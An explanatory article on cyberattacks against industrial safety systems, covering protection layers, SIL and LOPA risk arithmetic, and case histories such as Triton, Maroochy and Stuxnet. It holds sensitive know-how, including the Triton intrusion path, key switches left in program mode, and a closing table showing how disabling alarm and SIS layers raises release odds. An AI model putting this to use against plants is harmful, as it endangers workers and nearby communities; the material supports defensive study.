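# Cyberattacks on industrial safety systems as routes to chemical or radiological release

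## How do hazardous plants prevent releases, and where do computers come in?

Chemical plants, water works and nuclear sites hold large amounts of material that would hurt people if it got out. Most of it is ordinary industrial stock, such as chlorine for treating water or ammonia for making fertiliser. The poisonous substances are called toxic industrial chemicals, to distinguish them from poisons made as weapons. Process safety, a branch of engineering older than the computer, deals with keeping them inside their tanks and pipes. Computers now do most of the work of running these plants and much of the work of shutting them down when something goes wrong.

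Those computers raise a security question as well as a safety one, because someone who broke into them might be able to cause a release. In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant in the attack known as Triton. How serious the risk is depends on what safeguards prevent a fault from causing a release, and on how much of that protection is software.

The general term for these computers is operational technology (OT). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its 2023 guide to OT security, defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment, or that manage other devices that do. This definition also covers building controls and transport systems. Unlike in office IT, a wrong command in any of these systems can have a physical effect, such as moving a valve.

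### One tank, two systems

At a hazardous plant, for example, a pump might fill a closed tank with liquid ammonia, and overfilling the tank would be dangerous. A sensor measures the level. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, reads the sensor and closes the inlet valve as the level nears its target. Staff in the control room watch the level on an operator display, called an HMI or SCADA screen, and can change the target or stop the pump from there. Together, these parts make up the control system, which works continuously and whose purpose is production.

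The safety instrumented system (SIS) is a second set of equipment on the same tank. It has its own level sensor (set higher than the control system's), logic and shut-off valve. It rarely acts, but if the level passes the limit, it closes the valve regardless of what the control system is doing. The process then stays shut down until somebody resets it. The logic is usually a computer too, a PLC built to a stricter standard, but guidance on control systems from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also lists relays and pneumatic logic as options.

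A training chart in Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511 1* (2017) shows the sequence of protections along a rising line, with the top of the chart labelled "Boom". The control system keeps the process in its normal band. If the process rises above that band, an alarm calls for the operator. At a higher level the SIS trips, and above the trip point a mechanical device acts.

A British fuel depot went through most of that sequence in 2005, with no attacker involved. According to *Buncefield*, an account by the COMAH Competent Authority, the regulators responsible for major accident hazards, a tank was filling with petrol when its gauge stuck at 3.05 a.m. The control room screen showed a constant level while the petrol kept rising. Three alarms set at successively higher levels relied on the same gauge, so none of them could sound. A separate high-level switch should then have closed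 the inlet valves, but it was inoperable because the contractor had left off a padlock that held its test lever in the working position, apparently thinking the padlock was there to prevent tampering. Petrol began to spill from the roof vents at 5.37 a.m. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded, injuring over 40 people but killing no one. The retaining wall around the tank also leaked.

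### What the integrity levels demand

Each barrier in that story was, or should have been, a protection layer. IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the main international standard for safety systems in the process industries. India adopted its first edition (2003) unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009), which defines a protection layer as "any independent mechanism that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation". Examples include a relief valve, an emergency plan, and a vessel too small to hold much.

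Engineers compare layers by their probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a layer fails when the plant needs it. A PFD of 0.1 means one failure in every ten occasions. For safety instrumented systems, IEC 61511 groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a slide set on the parent standard, gives the same bands:

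| Safety integrity level | Average PFD | Factor by which it cuts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to just under 0.1 | more than 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to just under 0.01 | more than 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to just under 0.001 | more than 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to just under 0.0001 | more than 10,000, up to 100,000 |

The level applies to a particular safety function, such as "close the inlet when the tank is too full", and a plant may have hundreds of these functions. The current edition of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), does not specify which level a given plant needs. The owner has to determine that through a hazard assessment, based on how much risk remains after the other layers of protection.

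Reaching a level depends on design and testing as well as good parts. A SIL 1 function typically has one sensor, one logic processor and one valve, according to a table in the standard textbook from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE); a SIL 3 function has several of each, so that one can fail without disabling the function. A system that sits idle for years can break unnoticed, so staff have to test it at intervals, and the average PFD depends on how often they do. SIL 4 is rare. The first edition's guidance to designers was to avoid it where reasonably possible and to consider changing the process or adding other layers instead.

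These figures probably overstate the safety of many plants. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) argue that the usual SIL calculation covers the instruments but leaves out human errors, such as a technician leaving a safety function switched off after a test or miscalibrating several sensors in the same way. They argue that a function rated SIL 3 can drop to SIL 1 when those errors are counted.

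### One release in a million years

Bridges and Dowell's complaint deserves some weight because they helped create layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the method most of the industry uses to calculate the combined effect of several layers. LOPA multiplies how often something goes wrong by the chance that each layer in turn fails to stop it.

For the ammonia tank, suppose the control system develops a fault that would overfill it once in ten years, a frequency of 0.1 per year. An alarm sounds, and the operator fails to deal with it one time in ten. That leaves an unchecked overfill once in a hundred years. An SIS with a PFD of 0.01 stops all but one in a hundred of those, which brings the figure to once in 10,000 years. Last comes a relief valve, a spring-loaded valve that opens by itself under excess pressure and vents to somewhere that can handle the surplus. With a PFD of 0.01 it takes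 the figure to once in a million years:

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year

These inputs are ordinary. Under the first edition of IEC 61511, the assumed rate of dangerous failures for an ordinary control system could not be lower than 0.00001 per hour, or about one in 11 years. HSE takes 0.1 as the typical probability of failure for an operator in a well-designed system, and 0.01 as the best that exceptional care might achieve. An SIS with a PFD of exactly 0.01 is as reliable as SIL 1 allows. For relief valves, AIChE uses 0.01 as a screening value but notes that published figures range from 0.1 to 0.00001.

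Because the inputs are so rough, the answer is accurate to an order of magnitude at best, which is all Bridges and colleagues claim. For example, when several companies checked relief valves at their own sites, the valves failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time. But there was a 1% to 4% chance that somebody had left a neighbouring isolating valve shut, cutting the relief valve off from the tank, even with a tag in place to prevent it. The committee behind a later guidebook therefore set the PFD at 0.1 for relief valves with isolating valves beside them, until a site can prove a lower figure or fits more reliable safeguards. With that PFD, the calculated rate of ammonia releases from the tank is once in 100,000 years. The calculation also covers only one chain of events on one tank. At the original figure, a thousand such tanks would together have a release about once in a thousand years.

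Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently, meaning that the failure of one makes the failure of the next no more likely. The IEC defines two events A and B as dependent if the probability of both together is greater than P(A) × P(B). Dependence usually comes from a common cause, a single event such as a fire, a design error or a maintenance mistake that disables several devices. The three Buncefield alarms provided no protection on the night of the accident, although counting them as three independent layers, each with a 0.1 probability of failure, would have implied a thousandfold reduction in risk.

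Even slight dependence between layers can greatly increase the estimated risk. Suppose one control fault in a hundred also disables both the alarm and the SIS. Those cases reach the relief valve at a rate of 0.1 × 0.01 per year and get past it at 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 per year, or once in 100,000 years. That shared weakness contributes ten times as much risk as everything in the original calculation. Bridges and colleagues do not allow an analyst to count the same shift crew twice in one scenario. If the layers are not independent, they consider LOPA the wrong tool and require the analyst to trace the combinations of failures explicitly. A person who sets out to defeat several layers at once is also a common cause of failure, and nobody has a failure rate for that cause.

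### Which layers a computer can alter

For security purposes, then, it matters less how many layers a plant has than how many of them somebody could change through a keyboard. On the ammonia tank they sort roughly like this:

| Layer | What it does | Can software alter it? | Usual PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control system | Holds the level at its target | Yes | 0.1 at best |
| Alarm and operator | A person sees the warning and stops the pump | Partly | 0.1 |
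| Programmable SIS | Closes a separate valve at a fixed limit | Yes | Set by its SIL |
| Hard-wired trip | A switch cuts the pump through relays, with no program in between | No | Depends on design and testing |
| Relief valve | A spring gives way under pressure | No | 0.01, or 0.1 beside isolating valves |
| Containment wall | Holds spilled liquid | No | 0.01 |

An operator cannot be reprogrammed, but one in a control room still depends on computers because they act on what the display shows. At Buncefield, the supervisor's display showed that a tank had stopped filling when it had not. An operator who can walk out and read a mechanical gauge is a better barrier than one who has only the screen.

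The SIS's shut-off valve is mechanical, but it moves on a signal from the logic, so it is only as trustworthy as the program. This is one reason designers keep some protection outside the program. The first edition of IEC 61511 required a manual means of tripping the final valves, such as an emergency stop button, independent of the logic unless the plant's safety specification directed otherwise. HSE also advises plants to mix technologies, with relief valves and containment walls alongside the electronics, and to prefer simple solutions to complex ones.

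Mechanical layers are useful because software can't affect them, but they have limits. A relief valve responds only to pressure, and a wall holds liquid but not gas. Mechanical layers also decay, so they need good maintenance. The Competent Authority traced the leaks in the Buncefield wall to its joints, holes left by tie bars and the places where pipes ran through it.

### Why plants joined these systems to wider networks

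Control equipment once ran on its own wiring, often with no connection to the rest of the company or the internet. Most plants that connected it had practical reasons. A water utility with pumps spread across a county can supervise them from one control centre, and NIST illustrates such layouts with large numbers of remote stations. Remote access lets a supplier diagnose a fault without sending an engineer. Managers want production figures as they happen, and ordinary network equipment costs less than the special-purpose kind.

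Safety can also be a reason to connect systems. Staff at Buncefield had little control over the flow rate or timing of fuel from two of the three pipelines that fed their site, and the Competent Authority found that they lacked easily available information to manage the incoming fuel. A live data link is the obvious remedy for such problems.

Like control systems before them, safety systems are now partly networked, because operators need to see whether the SIS has tripped and whether someone has bypassed part of it for testing. The first edition of IEC 61511 required an ordinary control system to be separate and independent enough not to compromise the safety system. This requirement concerned how faults spread, so the two systems could still be connected by cable to exchange operating information, and could even share devices if the designer could show that a control failure would do no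 harm.

Safety standards were late to address deliberate interference. IEC 61511 gained a requirement for a security risk assessment in the 2016 edition of Part 1, which IEC (2026) still lists as current, with a 2017 amendment. A draft third edition of the parent standard, IEC 61508, sets requirements on malevolent action only for the hazard analysis stage and refers readers to separate security standards for the rest. IEC 61511 does not cover nuclear power stations, whose protection systems have their own rules.

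### The material is already there

The owner of an industrial site has already lawfully collected the hazardous material, so someone trying to cause a release there would not have to obtain it. The Buncefield depot, for example, had consent to hold 194,000 tonnes of fuel. By contrast, someone who wants a chemical weapon has to obtain the ingredients, make the agent, store it without being poisoned or caught, and find a way to spread it. Almost no one can obtain even the ingredients for a nuclear weapon.

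This route also limits the attacker. The site determines the substance, the quantity and the place, and its owner chose the substance for its industrial use, not for how well it kills. Sabotaging a nuclear power station would not cause a nuclear explosion; the danger is that radioactive material escapes from the fuel. The attacker needs no laboratory, but still has to understand one particular plant well enough to get past layers of protection that engineers designed around its worst faults. Export controls and inspections, which aim to keep the ingredients of weapons out of the wrong hands, do not protect a tank that its owner filled legally. Its protection depends on the security of the site and its networks, and then on the layers on the tank itself.

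## What happened in the Triton attack?

In 2017, intruders broke into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached its safety instrumented system (SIS), the equipment that shuts its processes down in an emergency. FireEye, the American security company that the plant hired to investigate, named the malware they planted there Triton. Dragos, a competitor that specialises in industrial systems, called it Trisis, and the US Department of Homeland Security called it HatMan. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia et al., 2022) describes it as the first publicly reported malware to target an SIS. The attack caused no physical damage, but it shut the plant down twice, which the attackers almost certainly did not intend.

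The plant was very probably Petro Rabigh, a 3,000-acre refinery and chemical works on the Red Sea coast that Saudi Aramco and Japan's Sumitomo Chemical launched as a joint venture. E&E News, an American energy news service, named it in 2019 from interviews and non-public documents, and the name also appears in the title of Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022). But according to Jeffries and colleagues, no company had come forward as the victim as of October 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* refers to the plant only as a foreign refinery.

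### Two shutdowns in one summer

It is unclear when the attackers first got in. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, gave the earliest date, 2014, on the podcast *Darknet Diaries*. In his account, the group studied the plant's industrial network, left, and came back in 2017 with a tool made for its safety system. Mandiant, FireEye's incident response unit, thought the attackers had spent at least a year on the company's office network before they reached the safety system. The U.S. Department of Energy dates their access to May 2017 at the latest, and the indictment begins in that month. These dates are compatible, since an indictment of one man need only cover what he did, but the 2014 date seems to rest on Lee's word.

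Accounts also differ on how the attackers got in. The U.S. Department of the Treasury, in *Treasury Targets Sanctions Evasion Networks and Russian Technology Companies Enabling Putin's War* (2022), blamed phishing (deceptive emails), while E&E News blamed a badly configured firewall. The indictment does not settle the question, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*.

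The attackers' next steps are clearer. According to Dark Reading's summary of the charges, they moved from the office network to a server that stored records of the plant's operation. From there, they used stolen credentials to reach an engineering workstation, a computer that engineers use to program the plant's systems. The workstation was connected to the plant's safety controllers, which were Triconex models made by the French company Schneider Electric.

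In June 2017, one of those controllers tripped and took part of the plant offline. Everything else seemed to be working normally, so nobody could see why. Schneider's specialists tested the controller on site and in their laboratory but found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. Prosecutors allege that the attackers had just installed an early version of Triton, and that the controller reacted to it within minutes.

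Several weeks later the attackers tried again, installing a revised version on one controller. Within hours it had copied itself to others. At 7.43 p.m. on Friday 4 August, during the Saudi weekend, six controllers failed at once and the plant shut down for more than a week.

These controllers protected the burners and the sulphur recovery unit, where the main hazard is hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous and flammable gas. The shutdown occurred because the controllers had detected an internal fault, and no gas was escaping. E&E News misleadingly describes it as a last-gasp effort to prevent a gas release and an explosion, although the same account says the engineers on shift saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor.

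### How investigators found the malware

At first the plant's staff thought the August shutdown was a mechanical problem too. Julian Gutmanis, who led Saudi Aramco's investigation according to E&E's sources, told Rhysider that he was first asked only to join a phone call to make sure security was not an issue. Then the plant's staff mentioned strange logins on a Friday night, and Gutmanis asked to fly out.

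The team arrived about two weeks after the shutdown. Management had already concluded that an idle plant cost too much and wanted it running. Gutmanis suspected an insider, or perhaps one of the many contractors on site, and thought a remote attack was the least likely explanation. The team used the engineering software to compare the program on each controller with the program that should have been there, and the two did not match. On the workstation, Naser Aldossary, another member of the team, noticed a folder named after a brand of printer, and a plant engineer told him the site had no printers of that brand. The malware was disguised as Schneider's own program for reading the safety system's logs. The team then used firewall records to trace the connection back through the plant's remote-access system to somebody outside.

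Aldossary remembered going outside and wondering whether the air was safe to breathe. The investigators were working in a plant whose safety system they no longer trusted, and they could not rule out that the intruders had left something that would go off if their connection dropped.

The intruders were still in the network. They deleted Triton from the workstation after the team had copied its contents, so the evidence narrowly survived. When the plant changed its passwords and began texting login codes, the attackers replaced the phone numbers on some accounts to receive the codes themselves. Prosecutors allege that the attackers returned some weeks after the second shutdown to search a file server for records of how the refinery had responded.

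By the autumn several companies were involved, and the attack did not stay secret for long. Somebody uploaded the malware to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files and shares them with paying members. Dragos came across it in mid-November, without knowing what had happened in Saudi Arabia. On 14 December 2017 FireEye published its account, which identified the victim only as a critical infrastructure organisation. According to that account, as quoted by CircleID (2017), the attackers had tried to reprogram the controllers, and some controllers had entered a "failed safe state" that stopped the process. Dragos had held back its own analysis, *TRISIS Malware* (2017), and released it once the news was out.

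### Why the controllers stopped the plant

Triton gave the attackers lasting access to a safety controller. Marina Krotofil, who analysed it at FireEye, told Rhysider that it sat in the controller's memory and did nothing until somebody sent it a signal. Until then, the controller was supposed to behave normally so that engineers wouldn't notice anything. The attackers could use Triton to read and change the controller's program and to run their own instructions. In principle, they could have made the SIS trip for no reason or stopped it from tripping when it should.

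The attackers got that far partly because staff had left key switches in the wrong position. Each Triconex controller has a physical key switch, and when it is set to "run", nobody can change the program over the network. To make a change, an engineer has to turn the key to "program" and afterwards turn it back. At this plant that meant a ten-minute walk from the control room each way, by Rhysider's account, and staff had left six controllers in the program position. The operators got a warning about it every day and cleared it each time. No intruder could turn the switches from a keyboard, but this barrier failed much as the padlock at Buncefield did, because people had not put it back in place.

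The network layout also helped the attackers. Jeffries and colleagues found that the Saudi plant had not separated its safety network properly. Dragos explained that many plants put the SIS on the same network as the control system, partly to save wiring, so anyone who breaks into that network can attack the SIS directly. Dragos also described an alternative in which the safety controllers and their workstation sit behind a firewall that lets readings out and blocks incoming commands. Engineers then have to walk to the workstation to change anything, but safety programs rarely need changing.

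A Triconex controller has three processors that run the same program and vote on every output. If one processor's output differs from the other two, the controller drops it. According to Jeffries and colleagues, a check on the new code failed and the SIS brought the process to a safe stop. Andrea Carcano, a founder of the security company Nozomi Networks, gave a slightly different account in Threatpost, in which one processor raised an alarm about a mismatch and all three then began a safety shutdown.

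Either way, the defence that worked was there mainly to catch random hardware faults, and it caught Triton because the malware had a bug. This offers plant owners little reassurance, since the attackers could fix the bug, and Jeffries and colleagues note that researchers have since made the malware work in test environments.

The June shutdown was a chance to catch the intruders two months earlier, but Schneider's staff were looking for a broken controller, because a trip with no visible cause usually suggests one. The malware may also have been gone by the time they looked, since it was stored in memory that a restart wipes.

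### What were the attackers trying to do?

Investigators recovered the tool that gave access to the controllers, but no instructions for what the SIS should do once the attackers controlled it. Krotofil said that nobody had uncovered a payload for causing damage, and Carcano also wrote that the final stage was missing. Every account of the attackers' purpose is therefore an inference from their behavior.

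FireEye inferred that the attackers were working towards physical damage. Its main argument, quoted by eWeek, was that they already had a reliable foothold in the control system and could have developed a way to manipulate the process or shut down the plant from there, but they went on to target the SIS. The obvious reason to do so is to stop the SIS from preventing an accident. FireEye held this view with "moderate confidence", according to The Washington Times (2017), and thought the attackers had caused the actual shutdown unintentionally. The Justice Department later alleged that the conspirators designed Triton to let the refinery run unsafely while appearing to operate normally, which would have allowed them to damage the plant and injure people nearby.

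I find the argument from the choice of the SIS fairly strong.

The choice of controllers is weaker evidence that the attackers meant to kill. They could only alter controllers whose key switches staff had left in the program position, and they searched for those. They may have targeted the sulphur recovery unit more because its switches were in that position than because a failure there could release toxic hydrogen sulphide.

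Dragos was more doubtful in 2017. Its analysts wrote that to cause real damage, an attacker has to know where the process would run out of control without the SIS and has no mechanical backup. They thought an intruder probably could not learn all of that from the network alone, and that any attack on an SIS was more likely to cause a shutdown. They did not have some of the malware's files, however, and Lee later said in the *Darknet Diaries* interview that the group was the only one publicly known to have shown both the intent and the capability to take human life.

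The attackers probably did not intend to cause the shutdowns at Petro Rabigh. They had easier ways to stop production, and both shutdowns put their access at risk. People close to the investigation told E&E News that the attackers seemed to want to stay on the controllers and wait for the right moment.

The attackers' waiting is consistent with a less immediate purpose. FireEye cautioned, in a passage that Silicon UK quoted, that such intrusions "may be preparation for a contingency". A state might want the ability to cripple a refinery in a future conflict without having decided to use it. If Russia was responsible, as the US government believes, it is difficult to see what it would have gained from an explosion that August. Relations between Moscow and Riyadh were improving, and King Salman met President Putin in Moscow two months after the malware was discovered.

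Some observers have suggested that the attackers used the plant to practise before moving on to other targets. The sequence of events gives this some support. An early version of the malware failed in June, a revised one failed in August, and the attackers then looked for records of the plant's response. Krotofil wondered whether the programmer had understood the consequences, or had believed that it was only a test. Lee rejected the idea that the attack was a training exercise, but allowed that the attackers may have learned from it. Testing in a laboratory would also have been much less likely to expose the attackers or endanger workers.

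The attackers could have been debugging their tool on a live plant to prepare it for later use there. There is good evidence that they wanted lasting, hidden control of the SIS and that the shutdowns were accidents. The evidence on whether anybody had decided to cause a release or an explosion is much weaker. The answer depends a good deal on what crashed the controllers in August. Carcano thought a likely explanation was that the attackers had sent a specific payload with an error in it, in which case a final stage did exist and nobody has recovered it. If installing the malware caused the crash, they may never have written a final stage.

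Even a tool for contingencies would have put the workers at risk. In the earlier ammonia tank example, switching off only the SIS would raise the calculated rate of releases a hundredfold, from once in a million years to once in 10,000 years.

### The case against a Moscow institute

Iran was the first suspect because it had a long rivalry with Saudi Arabia and investigators found signs that a group with suspected links to the Iranian government had probed Petro Rabigh's networks. But Iranian hackers had little record of breaking into complex industrial systems, and FireEye's early findings suggested Russian involvement.

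In October 2018 FireEye publicly linked the intrusion to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics (TsNIIKhM), a state-owned institute in Moscow. It had traced much of the group's activity to an internet address registered to the institute, and someone had used the same address to read public reports about Triton. An online nickname in one of the group's tools also led to a Russian social media site. FireEye expressed high confidence in the link, but it had no specific evidence that the institute had built Triton itself and inferred this from the institute's expertise. It could not rule out that employees had acted without approval, but thought this less plausible.

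Lee declined to blame any country. In Lee's experience at the National Security Agency, much of what private companies call high confidence would have counted as low or moderate. Carcano questioned the assumption that only a state could have carried out the attack. After taking Triton apart, Nozomi's researchers concluded that any motivated hacker with the right technical skills and some understanding of industrial systems could build something like it. This weakens the argument that Triton's sophistication points to a state, although the researchers had the finished malware to study, and building it was only one part of a long intrusion. Their finding does not affect the evidence from the internet address.

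The US government has since backed FireEye's conclusion. The Treasury sanctioned the institute on 23 October 2020, as RFE/RL's *U.S. Sanctions Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware That Targets Industrial Systems* (2020) reported. On 24 March 2022 the Justice Department unsealed a June 2021 indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute. He is charged with conspiracy to damage an energy facility, attempting to damage one, and conspiracy to commit computer fraud. The first two charges carry up to 20 years in prison each and the third up to five. A week after the unsealing, the Treasury also sanctioned Gladkikh, the institute's director and a deputy director. An indictment is only an allegation, as the Justice Department points out, and the Treasury's notice doesn't give the evidence for its conclusions.

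The indictment also alleges that between February and July 2018, after the reports about Triton had come out, the conspirators researched similar refineries in the United States and tried but failed to break into the computers of the company that owned them. If true, this suggests the group was interested in more than one Saudi plant.

### What changed, and where the group went next

Schneider disclosed the flaw in a security notice in late 2017 and advised owners how to protect themselves. According to Dragos, its newer controllers were already immune to this attack because they required the workstation and controller to authenticate each other. For owners of the older model, the most important precaution was to keep the key in the run position. The Justice Department later thanked Schneider for its public outreach and education after the attack.

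Gutmanis's team began checking more than 170 of its own plants, a number of which used Schneider controllers, for signs of the same intruders. Most of the advice to the wider industry was to properly apply measures that were already available. Jeffries and colleagues recommended separating the SIS from the control system, and the control system from the office network. They also recommended an alarm whenever a safety controller enters programming mode, training so that operators consider a cyberattack when equipment fails for no clear reason, and, for the worst hazards, protection layers that software cannot alter. IEC 61511 had already required a security risk assessment for a year when the attack happened.

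The group behind Triton, which Dragos calls Xenotime and FireEye called TEMP.Veles, remained active. In 2018 Dragos said the group was operating in several facilities, well beyond the Middle East, and targeting safety controllers from makers other than Schneider, according to SecurityWeek. In April 2019 FireEye disclosed that it had found the group inside a second critical infrastructure facility, according to Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON*.

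Around the same time, Dragos and an information-sharing centre for the power industry, which had been following the group since late 2018, found it probing at least 20 American electric utilities, according to Trend Micro's *Xenotime, Hacking Group Behind Triton, Found Probing Industrial Control Systems*. The group was also looking at power grids in the Asia-Pacific region. Such probing means scanning for ways in, which is far short of reaching a safety controller. A 2025 Dragos fact sheet for oil and gas companies still featured Xenotime, with a diagram of the route from a corporate network to a Triconex controller.

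## Has a cyberattack ever caused a dangerous release, and what makes one difficult?

As of December 2026, no cyberattack is publicly confirmed to have killed anyone by releasing toxic or radioactive material. One attack did cause a harmful release. In 2000 a former contractor sent false radio commands to sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire, a district of Queensland, Australia, and spilled 800,000 litres of raw sewage. A few other attacks wrecked equipment, which the Triton intruders did not do.

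### What the attacks damaged

The Maroochy attacker, Vitek Boden, had supervised the installation of the council's radio-controlled sewage system for a contractor, Hunter Watertech. He resigned in December 1999, and a month later the council refused him a job. Abrams and Weiss report in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* that he then drove around the area at least 46 times with stolen radio equipment, issuing commands to the pumping stations. Pumps stopped when they should have been running, and alarms did not reach the central computer.

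The council sent workers out to run the pumps by hand, but a station still overflowed on 26 March. The sewage flowed through more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area and into a tidal canal, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). It killed marine life and turned a creek black, but there are no reports of anyone falling ill. The spill was about 2% of the district's daily sewage flow. The response cost the council A$176,000 and the contractor more than A$500,000.

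The evidence for Maroochy is the best of any case because a jury heard it. When police stopped Boden's car on 23 April, they found one of the contractor's control units, a radio tuned to the system's frequencies, and a laptop whose start-up times matched the logged intrusions. The jury convicted him of computer offences, theft and causing serious environmental harm, and the judge sentenced him to two years in prison. An appeal court later set aside six of the convictions but did not change his sentence, according to the case history at Queensland Judgments, a database of the state's court decisions.

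Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, interfered with centrifuge motors at Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) calculated from inspectors' reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Up to a tenth of these fragile machines could break in an ordinary year, so roughly a year's worth seems to have failed within a few months. They could not prove that Stuxnet was responsible, and they considered badly made parts as another explanation. But the normal motor speed written into the malware matched that of the Iranian centrifuges, and President Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems in a limited number of them. The centrifuges spin uranium hexafluoride, a toxic and radioactive gas, but there is no confirmed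 report that any of it escaped or that the malware injured anyone.

The least documented case is an attack on a German steel mill, known almost entirely from a few lines in the 2014 annual report of BSI, Germany's federal office for information security. Attackers used deceptive emails to enter the mill's office network, then moved into the production network, where control components and then whole systems began to fail. Staff could not shut down a blast furnace in a controlled way, and the plant suffered massive damage. BSI did not name the mill or describe the damage further.

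Lee, Assante and Conway (2014), in *German Steel Mill Cyber Attack*, rated BSI's account "probably true", four on a scale of five, because the agency had a good record but nobody else could corroborate the account. They saw no indication of harm to people and credited the mill's physical safety systems. That is a reasonable guess, but BSI does not mention such systems. They also believed that the attackers meant to cause the damage, which BSI does not claim.

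On 27 June 2022, a machine at an Iranian steel works threw fire and molten steel across the factory floor. A group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed responsibility and published what looks like security camera footage. Tidy's BBC report, *Predatory Sparrow*, placed the fire at Mobarakeh Steel. *Predatory Sparrow operation against Iranian steel maker (2022)*, a case summary from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, places it at Khuzestan Steel, where production stopped for a few days. Khuzestan seems more likely, since that company admitted halting work.

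Khuzestan's chief executive said the company had thwarted the attack and, according to SecurityWeek, did not mention the explosion in the video. A local news channel cited by Arab News reported no structural damage, because a power cut had already idled the plant. That report is hard to reconcile with the footage. An Iranian opposition activist who investigates cyber-espionage told Tidy the footage was genuine, partly because workers had filmed the fire from another angle. Mobarakeh's chief executive said nobody there was hurt, and no injuries are known at Khuzestan. There probably was a fire, and the hackers probably started it, but the extent of the damage is unclear.

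### Could a deadly case have gone unnoticed?

This record is surely incomplete. The German mill is still anonymous, and the owners of the plant that Triton struck had not come forward five years later. Engineers also tend to look for a broken part first. At Maroochy the contractor reinstalled the whole system before it suspected a person, and confirming that suspicion took nearly two months. An attack that caused a small leak could easily have been recorded as an equipment failure. A release that killed many people is much less likely to be recorded as an accident, because it would bring a long investigation of every system on the site.

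A wave of intrusions hit American water systems in July 2026. According to the security company LevelBlue, Michigan authorities reported that all nine affected systems in the state had kept operating safely, with no known consequences for public health.

The absence of deaths is only weak evidence that killing people this way is hard, because the attackers may not have been trying to. Stuxnet's makers apparently wanted centrifuges to break in a way that looked accidental. Boden wanted revenge on a council and a former employer. Predatory Sparrow said it had taken care to protect innocent people, and its video shows workers leaving the area before the molten steel appears. Many observers took that care as a sign of a state operation and mainly suspected Israel, though nobody has proved it. An attacker who wanted casualties would not hold back like this, and the harm would then depend on how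 much the plant's engineering allowed.

### Why it is easier to stop a plant than to make it leak

Hazardous plants are designed to stop easily. Any one of a site's safety functions can halt part of the process if it detects a bad reading or an internal fault, and designers usually choose valves that move to their safe position when power or signal fails. A clumsy intruder is therefore likely to cause a shutdown, as the Triton attackers did twice. A release occurs only if the process goes beyond its limits and every layer that guards against that event fails to act.

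This protection is weaker where stopping a process can be dangerous. Sewage keeps arriving when the pumps stop, so the stopped pumps at Maroochy led directly to a spill. A blast furnace is full of molten metal and hot gas and needs an orderly shutdown, which staff at the German plant could not carry out. Many chemical processes do have a safe resting state, so an intruder who disrupted one by accident would probably cause a shutdown, as happened with Triton, rather than a release.

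Causing a release also requires knowledge of the particular process, which the attackers had, or probably had, in all four cases. Witnesses at Boden's trial said the intruder knew the system better than the council's own technical staff were likely to. BSI said the mill's attackers had detailed knowledge of its controls and production processes. If Stuxnet was aimed at Natanz, its developers knew which equipment drove the centrifuges, which Albright and colleagues found even the international inspectors did not know. CCDCOE cites Omree Wechsler, an expert at Tel Aviv University, who thought the attackers behind the Iranian fire had probably needed intelligence from inside the works and possibly physical access.

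Such knowledge is expensive to acquire and does not transfer well. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an analyst who estimated that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack, including a working replica of a group of centrifuges that ran on real uranium hexafluoride. Even then, the damage was limited. A later assessment by Albright's institute, reported by TradeArabia, concluded that destroying centrifuges through a cyberattack may be harder than people think. But the analyst quoted by Schneier also concluded that attackers who do not mind discovery could skip the disguise and spend much less. An insider like Boden already has most of the knowledge.

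An intruder also faces mechanical barriers, though it is hard to tell from the cases how much they helped. Natanz had safety systems designed to quickly empty the gas from a malfunctioning centrifuge, and the security company Symantec found nothing in Stuxnet that would stop them. But Albright and colleagues did not know whether those systems were independent of the controls the malware had taken over.

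Operators are the least predictable barrier. They notice odd noises and smells, and they can close a valve by hand or call for help. Iran shut down many of its centrifuges for months, which, according to the institute, probably limited further damage. The Maroochy crews reached the pumping stations, but there were too few people to keep up with all 142. Having time to act is not enough if the display is wrong. At Buncefield, no one stopped the flow in the more than two hours between the gauge sticking and the first spill.

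### The release calculation with an attacker in it

The earlier calculation for an ammonia tank assumed that the layers fail independently and gave one release in a million years. If a single intrusion instead causes the overfill and disables the alarm and the SIS, only the relief valve is left, and it has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed (a PFD of 0.01).

| What causes the overfill | Layers still working | Chance that it ends in a release |
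|---|---|---|
| A random control fault | Alarm and operator, SIS, relief valve | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000 |
| An intrusion that also disables the alarm and SIS | Relief valve | 1 in 100 |
| The same intrusion, where the relief valve has isolating valves beside it | Relief valve | 1 in 10 |
| The same intrusion at a tank with no mechanical layer | None | Certain, unless somebody happens to notice |

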